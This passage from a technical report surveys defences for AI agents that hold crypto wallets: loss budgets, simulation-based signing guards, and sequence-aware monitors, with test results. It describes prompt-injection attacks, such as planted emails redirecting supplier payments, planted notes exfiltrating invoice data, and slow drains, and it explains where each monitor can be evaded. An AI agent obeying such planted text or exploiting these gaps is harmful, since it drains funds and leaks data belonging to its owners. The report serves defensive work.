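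Agents can also trade frequently without being attacked. In a six-week live test by the University of Hong Kong, three models each made more than 1,000 trades, or about 24 a day, though the researchers had not prescribed any strategy. In the Alpha Arena contest, six models each traded with $10,000, and four of them lost between 31% and 63% of it, according to Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*. The organizer, Nof1, reported that trading costs dominated the early results because the agents traded too often for small gains. An agent can therefore run down an account through fees and poor decisions without an attacker, and a limit on total losses would help in that case too.

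### The same leak in investment funds

Fund designers recognized this problem before language models could trade. A manager on Enzyme can trade investors' money but has no general right to withdraw it, which is roughly the position of the company's agent. Enzyme's *Known Risks & Mitigations* warns that a manager can use permitted trades to move value from the fund into the manager's own accounts. The trades go through exchange connections that the fund allows, and the loss appears as a poor price.

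Enzyme considers it extremely difficult to prevent such theft entirely without restricting managers too much, so it aims to slow the loss enough for investors to notice and withdraw. For example, it limits how far trading can reduce the fund's share price in a day.

Enzyme had such a limit by October 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Code Assessment of the Enzyme Protocol v4 Sulu Smart Contracts* (2021), the auditing firm ChainSecurity lists the limit among the fund's policies and says that opportunistic behavior by managers is well documented.

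ChainSecurity also found a similar problem with network fees. A fund's owner could let the fund pay the fees for the owner's transactions. The fund would then top up a fee account to 0.2 ether ($500 at $2,500 per ether), which the auditors assumed was small compared with the fund's total value. But the owner could repeat permitted actions, and the fund would pay each time. ChainSecurity warned that investors had to trust the owner not to drain the fund's ether this way.

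Enzyme's approach depends on investors who watch the share price and can withdraw their money. If nobody at the company checks the agent's trades, a slower drain only delays the loss. At $36 a day, the company would lose about $13,000 in a year, and each day's loss would look like an ordinary trading cost.

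## Limits on cumulative loss of value

Spending limits count the full amount an agent puts into a trade, even though the wallet normally receives assets worth nearly as much in return. A loss limit instead adds up the net value the wallet loses in each transaction and blocks further transactions once the total reaches a set amount.

### From money sent to value lost

To measure a loss, the software values the wallet's holdings before and after a transaction and subtracts. The sum covers every asset in the wallet:

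loss = Σ price × (balance before − balance after).

Suppose the company's wallet holds 90,000 stablecoins and 4 WETH at $2,500 each, for a total of $100,000. The agent swaps 2,500 stablecoins for 0.99 WETH. The wallet now holds 87,500 stablecoins and 4.99 WETH, worth $99,975, so the loss is $25. If ether falls by 10% an hour later, the calculated loss is still $25, because the calculation uses the same prices before and after the trade.

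Counting only lost value lets honest trading continue under a much lower limit. Suppose the agent makes ten $2,500 swaps a week, each at a normal cost of 0.55%. An outflow counter like MetaMask's would record $25,000, but the value lost is only about $138. A loss limit of $300 a week would leave room for twice that loss and still stop a $25,000 transfer to a stranger, since the full amount would count as lost.

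Payments to suppliers also reduce the wallet's value, and the $1,200 invoice alone would exceed the $300 limit, so approved payments need a separate limit.

Like a spending limit in dollars, a loss limit needs a price for everything the wallet holds. If the software values an unpriced token at zero, the agent can give away all of it without recording a loss. Ghosh's system refuses any transaction that moves an unpriced token into or out of the wallet. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Makina Core Smart Contracts* (2026) reports that Makina, a system for managing funds across several blockchains, values such tokens at zero and relies on its operator when selling them, without checking the price. Enzyme, the fund platform, offers a rule that stops a manager from removing a valuable asset from the fund's accounts, but the rule exempts assets without a valid price.

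The prices can also be wrong. A price service such as Chainlink may wait to publish a new price until the market has moved by a set amount or a set time has passed. ChainSecurity notes that when a system combines two such feeds, their errors can add up. Suppose the reference price of ether is $2,500 and the market price is $2,525. An agent that sells 1 WETH for $2,500 loses $25, but the measured loss is zero, so repeating the trade at those prices would never count toward a cumulative limit.

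### Enzyme's slippage policy

Enzyme's funds can add up trading losses under a rule called the cumulative slippage tolerance policy. Each fund chooses a tolerance, such as 10%, which applies over seven days. As Enzyme's *Policies* describes it, every trade that loses value adds its slippage to a running total, and the total shrinks at a constant rate, fast enough to clear the full tolerance in seven days. Let T be the tolerance, S the total after the last trade, t the number of days since then and s the slippage on the new trade. The trade goes through only if

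max(0, S − T × t/7) + s ≤ T.

This is a refill limit, with the budget measured in lost value. With a tolerance of 10%, a fund that has had no recent losses can lose 10% in one trade at the start of Monday, which uses up the tolerance. By noon on Thursday, half of the tolerance is available again, so another trade can lose 5%. By the following Monday, a third trade can lose 5% more. The losses in the first week add up to 20 percentage points. If each trade involved all the money the company had left, its $100,000 would fall to $81,225, since the losses compound.

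web3-ethereum-defi's *enzyme.policy*, the documentation of a programming library that can set up Enzyme funds, says a fund with this policy "can bleed only 10% a week". That is about right after the first week, but the fund can lose twice that in the first seven days. A limit of 10% a week also isn't very reassuring, because an attacker who took 10% immediately and 10% of the remainder every week would have more than half of the money after six weeks.

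Enzyme's description does not specify whether slippage is a percentage of the trade or of the whole fund. Suppose a fund with $100,000 loses $30 on a $1,000 trade, which is 3% of the trade but only 0.03% of the fund. If slippage is measured against the trade, a fourth such trade on the same day would fail, after total losses of $90. If it is measured against the fund, the fund could make more than 300 such trades. The 20-point bound holds in both cases as long as no trade is larger than the fund, but measuring against the trade would restrict honest managers who trade often much more.

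The policy also covers only some of a manager's actions. It counts losses on trades made through adapters, the contracts that connect a fund to exchanges and similar services. It skips adapters on a list kept by the Enzyme Council, which considers them impossible to use for draining value. It doesn't count losses on external positions, Enzyme's term for holdings, such as loans, that aren't ordinary tokens in the fund. On an older page, Enzyme warns that a manager could move a fund's assets into external positions, where investors can't reach them, and hold them for ransom. It suggests that funds with a completely untrusted manager exclude external positions.

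Enzyme used to present the slippage policy as one way to slow a theft until investors could leave. Its current documentation gives poorly executed trades and misconfigured routes as examples of what the policy guards against. It describes the rules for managers as "operational guardrails, not a security boundary against a malicious or compromised asset manager" and tells funds to appoint only managers they would trust as much as the fund's owner. Enzyme's bug bounty program doesn't cover ways for a manager to get around the rules.

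The documented rule is the same in both versions, so the arithmetic still holds, but Enzyme now endorses the rule less strongly. An agent that reads strangers' emails is the kind of manager Enzyme now tells funds not to appoint. A company could still use the policy to limit its agent's trading losses, but it shouldn't make the policy its only protection.

Enzyme has also developed a contract that measures losses across the whole fund, described in ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Sulu Extensions XV Smart Contracts* (2024). The contract holds the manager role, and the trader sends batches of calls through it. It tracks how much the fund's share price has lost through these calls over a rolling period, and blocks any call that would take the total above a set tolerance. The fund's owner chooses both the tolerance and the length of the period. Since the share price reflects everything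 in the fund's accounts, a loss on a loan should count in the same way as a loss on a swap.

### Waiting periods and daily loss limits

Makina is designed to limit losses even if an attacker steals the operator's key, and it does this without keeping a running total. The operator can use only instructions that a risk manager has approved. When the operator changes an investment, the contract values it before and after, and cancels the action if the loss exceeds a set percentage. The operator must also wait for a set time, the cooldown, before using the same instruction again.

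If an instruction has a loss cap of 1% and a cooldown of a day, an agent managing $100,000 can lose at most $1,000 a day through it. But each instruction has its own cooldown, even if several do nearly the same thing, so an agent with eight such instructions could lose about $7,700 within minutes. ChainSecurity warns that a malicious operator can take up to the sum of all the allowed losses in a short time, including those on other blockchains if there is time to move money between them. It therefore advises risk managers to approve as few instructions as possible and to remove unused ones.

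ChainSecurity also describes losses that happen after the operator's action. Suppose a fund borrows against its ether. If ether's price falls too far, the lending service lets other people buy the collateral at a discount (a liquidation). This happens in a separate transaction, so no limit that compares balances immediately before and after the operator's action can catch the loss. A malicious operator could leave a loan close to liquidation and profit from the discount. ChainSecurity advises allowing loans only where a liquidation would cause an acceptable loss.

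In the version that ChainSecurity first reviewed, the contract capped the loss on each transfer between blockchains but required no wait before the next one, so an operator could repeat the largest permitted loss as quickly as the bridge accepted transfers. A later version added a cooldown for transfers that leave a secondary blockchain.

Makina Lite applies some of the same ideas to a single owner's account, which is closer to the company's situation. According to ChainSecurity, the owner approves every type of operation in advance and can either trust the operator fully or choose one of two stricter modes.

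Aera, whose developers include the fund manager Gauntlet, combines a cap on each trade with a daily limit on total losses. Its checks run in separate contracts called hooks. Gauntlet's *Aera V3 Hooks* explains that one hook can compare a swap's minimum output with a reference price before the swap, and another can confirm afterwards that no token approvals remain. Other hooks can check a whole batch of operations. If any check fails, the batch fails.

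A limit on cumulative loss works only if the code counts losses correctly. Cantina's *aera-contracts-v3*, a security review, reports a flaw, since fixed, that let Aera's counter record a loss of about 407 DAI when the fund had lost about 26,568. The reviewers suggested counting the largest loss that each trade's minimum output would allow, instead of measuring the actual loss from balances. That overstates most losses, so honest traders would use up the daily limit sooner, but the counter would no longer depend on accurate balances. The reviewers also found that, because of rounding, a cap of 0.01% on the loss from a single trade could allow almost 0.02%. This small error matters more when an agent makes thousands of trades.

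### How Proof-Gated Signing works

Ghosh's system, which *Proof-Gated Signing* introduced in September 2026, limits the loss on each batch of calls and adds up the losses over a session. Its signing service, called the guard, works together with a smart-contract wallet. A proposed batch goes through five steps:

1. The guard runs the batch on a private copy of the blockchain and records every change in balances, token approvals and ownership of the wallet's contracts.
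2. It refuses the batch if money would go to an unapproved account, if an untrusted spender would keep an approval, if a contract would change owner or if an unpriced token would move.
3. It calculates the loss and refuses the batch if the loss is too large for any prices within 0.5% of the reference prices.
4. It works out conditions that the real transaction must meet. For example, the wallet must not pay out more than in the simulation, and must receive at least 99% of what it received there.
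5. It signs the batch together with these conditions. The wallet makes the calls, tests the conditions and cancels everything if one of them fails.

The loss in step 3 is the fall in the wallet's value, minus payments to approved payees. Let L be this loss, V the value that leaves the wallet apart from those payments, and S the losses so far in the session. With the settings in Ghosh's tests, a batch must satisfy both

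L ≤ 3% × V + $25

and

S + L ≤ $5,000.

The first condition allows ordinary trading costs but not large giveaways. The second, the session budget, limits the total loss from a series of acceptable trades.

The first condition is stricter than it looks because the guard checks each trade at the worst prices in the range. Suppose an agent sells 110,000 stablecoins for ether worth $107,360 at the reference price, a loss of 2.4%. The guard also checks the trade with the stablecoin worth 0.5% more and ether worth 0.5% less. At those prices, the agent gives up $110,550 for $106,823 and loses $3,727. The formula allows a loss of only about $3,342, so the guard rejects the trade. For trades of this size, the real limit is a loss of about 2% at the reference price, so a trade that loses 1.8% still passes.

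The guard uses a solver, a program that either proves that no prices in the range would break the policy or finds some that would. The guard can then give the agent or its owner a concrete reason for a refusal, such as a loss of $3,458 if WETH is at $2,487.50 and USDC at $1.005. Ghosh acknowledges that this policy doesn't need a solver, because the worst case is always at the ends of the price ranges, where a simpler calculation would find it. The solver would be useful for more complicated policies, such as a minimum total holding of stablecoins.

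The formula can't distinguish a real bridge from a fake one. Both take tokens from the wallet and return nothing immediately, so the guard counts the whole amount as a loss and blocks the transaction. To use a real bridge, the owner has to add it to a list of approved destinations, and the protection then depends on the quality of that list.

### Conditions checked at execution

The guard's first three steps reflect the state of the blockchain when the check runs. As with any check before signing, that state can change before the network executes the transaction, for instance because someone has traded ahead of it.

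A minimum output on a swap can go out of date in the same way, so one Ethereum Improvement Proposal would instead compare the result with a current reference price at execution.

Ghosh's wallet compares its balances before and after the batch inside the same transaction, so nobody can change anything between the last call and the test. Gearbox, a lending service, already offers a similar check. According to Gearbox's *Controlling Slippage*, an account can start a series of operations by recording the balances it expects at the end, and the whole series fails if the final balances are lower. Unlike a minimum output on a single swap, this check works across several steps.

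Ghosh also proves that any result meeting the conditions satisfies the loss policy. The guard, rather than the agent, sets these conditions. A misled agent could set a swap's minimum output to zero, as happened in three of the attacks Ghosh tested.

The attacker gained nothing in the fifty scenarios where something changed after the check. In thirty, the transaction failed because the wallet would have ended up with too little. In ten, the wallet would have paid exactly the intended amount, but a raised transfer fee would have left the payee with only 10–70% of it. Checking the wallet's own balances would not have revealed this loss, so only a separate condition on the payee's balance caught it. When Ghosh removed that condition, the attacker kept 30–90% of every payment.

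In the last ten, the attacker could read the conditions in the pending transaction and tried to take as much as they allowed. The 1% tolerance on the amount received left too little to cover the exchange's fees, so the attack wasn't profitable. Without a guard, the same attacker took between $13,300 and $32,300 each time. Ghosh warns that this outcome depends on the size of the trades and the exchange's pools. With lower fees, an attacker could take up to about 1% of what the wallet was due to receive, so the tolerance affects security as well as convenience.

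### What the tests found

Ghosh compared the system with simpler defences in 260 scripted scenarios, made up of ten variants each of 14 kinds of attack and 12 kinds of legitimate activity. Each attack scenario started after the agent had proposed the harmful transactions. Ghosh counted an attack as harmful if, without a defence, more than $1 reached an attacker or became unrecoverable, or if a contract holding the wallet's funds changed owner. This definition didn't depend on any defence's rules.

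| Defence | Attacks prevented (of 140) | Legitimate activity passed (of 120) | Total loss to attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Static allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and loss policy, no conditions at execution | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Full system without the payee condition | 86.4% | 97.5% | $80,000 |
| Full system | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

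The allowlist performed better against attacks than the much more elaborate simulation. The forty attacks it missed all used approved contracts and changed something after the check. It also blocked twenty legitimate scenarios, which used exchange pools that weren't on its list or made trades it didn't recognize. The full system blocked only three, all large swaps.

The nine attacks that the full system failed to prevent were all slow drains. In each, the agent made 20 to 30 swaps in an attacker's exchange pool, losing about 1.8% on each swap. In a tenth variant, the guard refused the first swap because it would have lost too much. In the other nine, the $5,000 budget limited the attacker's gain to between $4,530 and $4,760 each. The gains stayed below $5,000 because the guard refused the next swap once its possible loss exceeded the remaining budget. These nine drains account for all of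 the $42,000 in the table.

Without a defence, the same kind of drain took between $5,700 and $10,800, so the budget saved only about $1,000 in the mildest cases. However, the drains in the test were short, and the budget would have capped the loss from a 200-swap drain at the same amount.

The static allowlist stopped all ten slow drains, but only because the attacker's pool wasn't on the list, so this result doesn't show that it is the better defence against them. Ghosh notes that a drain through an approved exchange would have passed. The company has to worry most about that kind of drain, because its agent can already trade only on an approved exchange.

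The language model that Ghosh used as a reviewer caught none of the five slow drains it was given, with or without the simulation's results. This shows little about whether a model could recognize a drain from a series of trades, because Ghosh shuffled the transactions and told the model to judge each one independently.

When given the simulation's results, the reviewer caught all five attacks that used a fake exchange pool, up from one, and approved more legitimate activity. But the results also made some attacks look safe, because the simulation ran before the attacker changed anything. The reviewer approved all five attacks that replaced a pool's code after the check, compared with two when it didn't have the results. An owner who adds a reviewer should therefore make clear that a transaction can still be harmful when executed, even if its simulation showed no problems.

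Ghosh designed both the attacks and the defence, though some of the attacks targeted the defence's known weak points. An independent audit found that the first version counted a payment at the amount the agent intended to send, even if the token's owner took part of it as a fee, so the fee didn't register as a loss. The current version counts only what the payee received in the simulation. The simulated market was simpler than a real one, with reference prices that never changed, and Ghosh did not measure how often real transactions differ from their simulations.

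### Budgets that start again

Ghosh's budget resets each session, so an attacker who can continue across sessions can take up to $5,000 in each. If the company used the same settings and began a session every day, slow drains could empty its $100,000 in about twenty days. A $5,000 budget is also much too high for the company. In the tests, it was about 0.27% of a $1.85 million wallet, and the same share of $100,000 would be $270.

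Lowering the budget would block more honest trading, and even the $5,000 budget blocked 9 of the 200 transactions in Ghosh's legitimate sessions. Those sessions included a simulated trader that returned the exchange's prices to the reference price after every transaction. Without that trader, the exchange and reference prices drifted apart, the measured losses grew, and only 155 of the 200 transactions passed, compared with 183 when the trader was present. An owner whose agent suddenly hits its loss limit should therefore check the price feed before assuming theft.

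The company could avoid the daily restart by keeping one total across all sessions, as Enzyme does for a fund. With a maximum of $300 that refills at $300 a week, its agent could lose $300 immediately and about $15,900 in a year. A lifetime loss budget of $3,000 would limit total losses to that amount. At a normal trading cost of $138 a week, legitimate trades would use up the budget in about five months, and a person would then have to check where the money went before renewing it.

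## Rules that judge a whole sequence of actions

A budget for lost value still tracks a single total, and some harm doesn't show up in any total. Suppose the company's policy engine takes its list of approved recipients from the supplier payment addresses in the accounting system, and the agent is allowed to update those addresses. A thief posing as a supplier sends an email announcing a new address. The agent changes the record and, an hour later, pays the supplier's $1,200 invoice to the thief's address. Changing the record moves no money, and the payment goes to an approved recipient for an amount the company owes.

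If the agent had paid the invoice first and changed the record afterwards, the supplier would have received this payment. The total is $1,200 in either order, so any spending cap would allow both or block both. The company could forbid the agent to change payment addresses, but then a person would have to do it. It could instead adopt a rule about the sequence that forbids the agent to pay a changed address until a person has confirmed the change. For each supplier, the policy engine would have to store only whether the address has changed since the last confirmation.

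### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor is a component that watches a program's actions and can block them. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) is the classic account of which rules a monitor can enforce. Schneider's monitor follows a program step by step and halts it when the next step would break the rule. Because it has a record of past steps but cannot predict future ones, it can enforce only rules of the form "this never happens", known as safety properties. A run that breaks such a rule does so at a specific step, and no later step can undo the violation.

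A simple example is a rule that forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a certain file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read the file. The rule about changed addresses works the same way, except that a confirmation clears the record.

A spending limit is also a safety property. If an agent may spend no more than $2,000 in 24 hours, the monitor can refuse the payment that would exceed the limit. With a rule such as "the agent served the task well", the monitor can't identify a step that breaks the rule for good, because the agent might still recover however badly the work has gone. Stopping the agent wouldn't complete the task either.

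A monitor that refused every payment would satisfy every "never" rule, so an owner has to test separately whether the monitor allows legitimate work.

### Local and cumulative violations

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes local violations, which can be detected from the proposed action alone, from cumulative violations, which can be detected only by also looking at earlier steps. A payment to a forbidden address is a local violation, while the payment to the thief's newly recorded address is a cumulative one.

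In their own example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send this file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains invoice details the user wanted to keep private.

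Their monitor records what the agent's tools actually did, not what the agent reports. When the agent writes a file, the monitor marks it as derived from everything the agent used to make it. This can overstate what the file contains, but it ensures that no sensitive source drops out of the record. Before each consequential action, the monitor returns one of three verdicts:

- **Unknown**, if the record is too incomplete to judge the action.
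- **Violation**, if the action and its history together would break the user's rule.
- **Allowed**, otherwise.

The researchers tested the monitor on 24 attack scenarios, each paired with a harmless version, using two small open-weight models. They set it to block unknown actions as well as violations. Attack runs with an unauthorized effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for Qwen3-8B. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

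In a separate check, the monitor detected 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. The researchers then removed parts of the monitor to see which mattered. The last column gives the results for Llama.

| Monitor | Cumulative violations caught (of 80) | Attack runs with an unauthorized effect (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 | 6 |
| No record of what each file derives from | 48 | 18 |
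| No comparison with the user's rule | 30 | 27 |
| No memory of earlier steps | 16 | 31 |

The 80 violations are scripted variations on 16 scenarios, so the exact rates mean little, but the drop from removing memory is too large to be an artifact of the scripts.

An owner could instead show the history to a person. In another experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's rule. They approved 55.0% of the bad requests with an ordinary approval prompt, 32.5% when they also saw the user's original instruction and a full log, and 24.2% when the display also connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. The last improvement is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer bad approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, the volunteers approved 7 of 30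 bad requests with each of the two displays that included the log.

Even with the best display, people let through about a quarter of the violations, and they knew they were in a study. A company's staff would see far fewer bad requests and might check less carefully.

### Permissions that each attempt uses up

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for writing rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions. The component that applies the rules is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the researchers proved that its central checks work as specified. The proofs don't cover the Python code that translates the rules and calls the tools, so an owner still has to trust that code.

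In their main example, an agent may send the public part of a private report to Alice, once, at the address listed in a directory. When the agent proposes the message, Agenra does the following:

1. It retrieves the stored text and address that the agent refers to. The agent therefore can't claim to send the public summary and send the raw report instead.
2. It looks for an unused permission in the user's list and another in the application's list. Both lists must allow the message.
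3. It checks that the text came from the tool that removes private fields, and that the address matches the one from the designated directory lookup.
4. It charges both permissions and only then sends the message.

A rule can also require a step between two others, such as a review between reading a file and sending it. The company could use one to require confirmation between an address change and a payment.

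Agenra counts the permission as used even if the message fails to send, whereas AWS's payment service restores the budget after a failed payment. Agenra's rule prevents double payments when the outcome is uncertain, but a brief network fault could leave a supplier unpaid until the owner grants another attempt.

When permissions run out, widening one can also block a sequence of payments that was allowed before. Suppose the company's list has a permission for one payment to supplier B, followed by a permission for one payment to supplier A, and Agenra always uses the first permission that fits. The company then widens the first permission to cover either supplier. If the agent pays A first, it uses up the widened permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B. The agent can no longer pay A and then B, but it can now pay A twice.

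Agenra can check a proposed change for this problem before the owner adopts it. The researchers tested the check on 51 changes they wrote. It approved all 21 that kept every legitimate workflow intact and none of the 30 that broke one. The check covers only usefulness, not safety, so it also approves raising Alice's limit to two messages, since everything that worked before still works.

The evidence that Agenra stops attacks is weaker. Planted instructions led an unguarded Qwen model to send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs, and a Hermes model in 1 of 20. Agenra blocked all of these messages, but so did a simple guard the researchers wrote by hand for this task. With or without a guard, the attacks also disrupted the legitimate work, which Qwen finished in only 5 of 20 runs and Hermes in 10. Agenra's main advantage over the simple guard is therefore that it can check changes to the rules.

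### Tying each payment to the task and its evidence

Agenra's rules have to exist before the task starts. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGrant*, instead derive them from each request. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file:

1. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model turns the request into a contract. The contract states which actions the agent may take and how often, which steps it must complete, where each important value must come from, and what counts as success. A conventional program checks the contract for gaps and contradictions.
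2. The agent reads the bill. The account number and amount count as evidence only if they come from the source named in the contract.
3. The agent proposes a payment. The monitor checks that the contract allows it, that this step is due, that the evidence supports the recipient and amount, and that the budget for such calls isn't used up.
4. The monitor issues a certificate for one call with exactly these values.
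5. After the call, the monitor compares the result with the certificate and marks the step as complete only if the payment succeeded.

With TraceGrant, no attack succeeded in 949 cases from AgentDojo, the benchmark whose banking tasks Yu and colleagues used, compared with 9.64% without a defence. The agent completed 80.71% of tasks when there was no attack, down from 85.28%. None of 400 attacks succeeded on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench. That result is less impressive because those attacks work by adding malicious tools, and TraceGrant excluded any tool that wasn't there at the start.

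The researchers then designed 100 attacks with full knowledge of the defence, and two succeeded. In one, the attacker had replaced the account number and amount in the bill. The values came from the right file, so TraceGrant certified the payment. In the other, the user asked the agent to adjust a scheduled rent payment according to a landlord's notice, in which the attacker had inserted a new account number. The agent changed both the amount and the recipient. The contract required evidence for the amount but not for the recipient, which was an optional field.

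Both attacks resemble the false email to the company. TraceGrant can verify that an account number came from the landlord's notice, but not that it belongs to the landlord.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses a similar design but treats failed calls differently. It reserves one use of a permission before each call and returns it only after verifying that the call did not happen, so the use stays reserved if the outcome is unknown. This seems better than Agenra's rule for invoices, provided the payment service can reliably confirm a failure.

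To measure what each check contributes, the researchers collected 285 unauthorized proposals and added the checks one at a time.

| Checks in use | Unauthorized proposals accepted (of 285) |
|---|---|
| The tool | 254 |
| The tool and the source of its arguments | 231 |
| These and the stage of the task | 118 |
| These and the number of uses left | 5 |

ToolFence accepted all 227 legitimate proposals at every level. The size of the last two drops depends partly on how many wrong-stage and repeated calls the researchers deliberately added. The five remaining failures came from a single task, in which the user's own request identified the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

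With the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 21.2% to zero. On AgentLAB, a benchmark whose attacks unfold over many steps, attacks still succeeded 29.4% of the time, down from 76.3%. This may be partly because ToolFence lets a second language model approve permissions that the original plan left out. According to Li and colleagues, an attacker who spreads instructions across several records can make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the task, and the second model may then approve too much. But in another test, the agent completed only 35.8% of tasks without such approvals, compared with 44.3% with them.

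### Budgets that grow with verified progress

An owner can also make part of a budget depend on completed work. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this on the fees an owner pays for the language model. A malicious tool can raise these fees by returning a very long text, which the agent's software resends to the model with every later call. A low cap on total fees limits the damage but also interrupts long legitimate tasks.

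In this design, the agent's spending cap starts at $0.10. It rises to $0.13 when 7 of 10 milestones are complete, and to $0.16 when all 10 are. The host, the software that runs the agent, verifies each milestone and ignores progress claims from the model or its tools. This rule is still a safety property, since it forbids the agent from spending more than $0.10 before the host has verified seven milestones. It lets a monitor act on the part of "the task was served well" that a program can check.

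The researchers ran 24 legitimate tasks under this budget and again under a fixed cap of $0.10.

| | Fixed cap | Budget that grows with progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Tasks stopped early by the cap | 9 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average cost | $0.099 | $0.113 |

The order of the runs affected the comparison. Under the fixed cap, 4 of 12 tasks succeeded when it was run first and 9 of 12 when it was run second, perhaps because the provider charges less for text it has recently processed. Under the growing budget, 11 of 12 succeeded in either order.

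A fixed cap of $0.16 would presumably have let most of these tasks finish too. The growing budget has the advantage of stopping an agent that makes no progress at about $0.10, but this comparison included no attacks. An attacker who let the agent do its real work could still use the full $0.16. The loss bound must therefore include the highest budget level plus the cost of the last call, because the cap only blocks calls after the one that crosses it.

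The company could apply the same idea to purchases. An agent buying ten datasets might start with $1,000 and receive another $300 once a program had opened and checked seven of them. If a message from the seller counted as a milestone, a dishonest seller could release the money without delivering anything.

### Who writes the rules and what they leave out

The right rules can prevent a lot of harm even when the model fails. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) gave five small models tasks that included planted instructions, recorded the action each model chose, and then submitted that same action under several sets of permissions. Between 8.9% and 37.8% of the models' valid decisions led to a harmful action under broad permissions, while none did under permissions limited to the task.

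The research team supplied the correct permissions for each of the 128 scenarios in advance. An owner whose agent receives new requests every day can't do that by hand. These permissions did not take earlier actions into account, but rules that do so present the same difficulty, which is why TraceGrant and ToolFence have a language model write the rules.

Liao and colleagues compared 97 of these contracts with human-written references and found none that allowed more than its reference. But the rent payment went wrong because a contract had left a field open. Such a comparison can't reveal a missing restriction if the reference lacks it too.

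As with spending limits, a missing restriction is harder to notice than one that is too strict. Agenra's original policy for the report, for example, let the agent send Alice any public text, when it should have allowed only text from the tool that removes private fields. When the researchers replayed messages from their live tests, the policy allowed five that contained text from elsewhere. The handwritten guard refused all five. Adding the missing rule blocked them and kept all six legitimate ways of doing the task. The agent could still run an attacker's text through the tool and send the result until the researchers added a second rule about the tool's input.

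### What the monitor cannot observe

A monitor can only check events in its record. When Hossain and colleagues removed some events from the record, their monitor caught 51 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. Few attacks got through, because the monitor blocked actions it could not check, but the agent completed only 76.7% of its harmless tasks. An owner with incomplete records must accept either missed violations or blocked work. Sending the actions that the monitor cannot check to a person, as the researchers suggest, would recover some of that work.

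A tool can also do more than its description states. Shivakumar and colleagues registered a tool without declaring all its effects, and Agenra allowed an undeclared deletion.

The rule could miss a change made outside the agent's tools. If a thief edited the supplier's address through a web form, the monitor would detect only the payment. The company could instead store the last address that a person confirmed for each supplier and refuse any payment to a different one. This would be more reliable because it wouldn't depend on observing the change.

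### A new session with an empty history

Many of these records last for only one task. Agenra's guarantees start from a fresh task, and Liao and colleagues leave tasks that span several sessions to future work. If the company's agent changed the supplier's address on Monday and paid the invoice in a new session on Tuesday, a monitor that started with an empty history would find nothing wrong. Similarly, a permission for one payment per task would allow a second payment in the next task, and Ghosh's loss budget resets each session.

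If everything carried over, an approval from last week could authorize a payment today. ToolFence therefore issues permissions for one task only and ignores text in the agent's memory that claims an action was approved earlier. Between sessions it keeps only the form of a permission, such as a payment whose recipient and amount must both come from the user's request, without storing account numbers or amounts. In one test, keeping these forms halved the number of times the reviewing model had to decide, without increasing the number of successful attacks.

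The company could divide its records in the same way. Approvals would expire with the session, but running totals would remain until a payment window ended, and unconfirmed changes would remain until a person had checked them. The list of confirmed addresses would also have to outlast the session, stored where the agent can read it but not edit it.

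## Who can widen the limits and how a drain is stopped

A $2,000 daily cap protects the company only if neither the agent nor anyone steering it can raise the cap. Wallet providers differ considerably in how they handle rule changes.

### Who approves a change

Cobo puts an agent's limits in a pact, an authorization for a single task. The agent drafts the pact, which states a purpose, a plan, policies and the conditions that end the pact. The owner can approve, reject or adjust the draft, as Cobo's *Review and approve pacts* explains. Once the pact is active, Cobo keeps the limits fixed, and an agent that needs wider limits has to submit a new pact. The owner should read the policies most carefully, because the policy engine enforces them. It doesn't enforce the statement of purpose, which a misled agent may have written.

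According to Cobo's *Pacts*, the agent counts as the wallet's owner until someone pairs the wallet with Cobo's app, and until then its pacts take effect without anyone's approval. The company should pair the wallet before putting money in it. A new pact may also bring a new spending counter, since Cobo describes the rolling counters as part of each pact's policies. If the second pact's counter starts from zero, approving two pacts of $2,000 a day would let the agent spend $4,000 a day.

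Circle lets the owner change limits at any time but sends a one-time code by email to confirm each change. The owner has to reset an existing rule before replacing it. Resetting the only transfer limit should be safe, because Circle then applies its default of 100 USDC a month. Resetting an address list is riskier because the wallet presumably has no list until the owner enters the new one, and the agent shouldn't be running in the meantime.

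Wang's protocol, AESP, requires a person to authorize changes that broaden what an agent may do. Wang sorts these changes into eight types, with two levels of confirmation. The stricter level requires a fingerprint or face scan on the owner's phone.

| Change | Confirmation |
|---|---|
| Raise any spending limit | Fingerprint or face scan |
| Widen the agent's scope, such as from payments to negotiation | Fingerprint or face scan |
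| Clear the address list | Fingerprint or face scan |
| Add an address | Ordinary review |
| Remove the restriction on operating hours | Ordinary review |
| Lower the minimum balance | Ordinary review |
| Turn off review of first payments | Ordinary review |
| Extend the expiry date | Ordinary review |

At either level, the component that signs transactions accepts the change only with a signature from the owner's device. Adding an address to the list probably belongs at the stricter level, because a thief whose address is on it can receive funds up to the spending limits, as if there were no list.

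MetaMask makes it easier to tighten the rules than to loosen them. According to MetaMask's *Trading modes*, an owner can switch immediately to Guard Mode, which enforces allowlists and a 24-hour limit, but has to approve a switch to the looser Beast Mode. This is sensible, because an owner who suspects a theft shouldn't have to wait for a confirmation. However, a single approval of Beast Mode removes both the allowlists and the 24-hour limit. MetaMask still holds transactions that it classifies as malicious or risky, but it may not flag an ordinary payment to a stranger.

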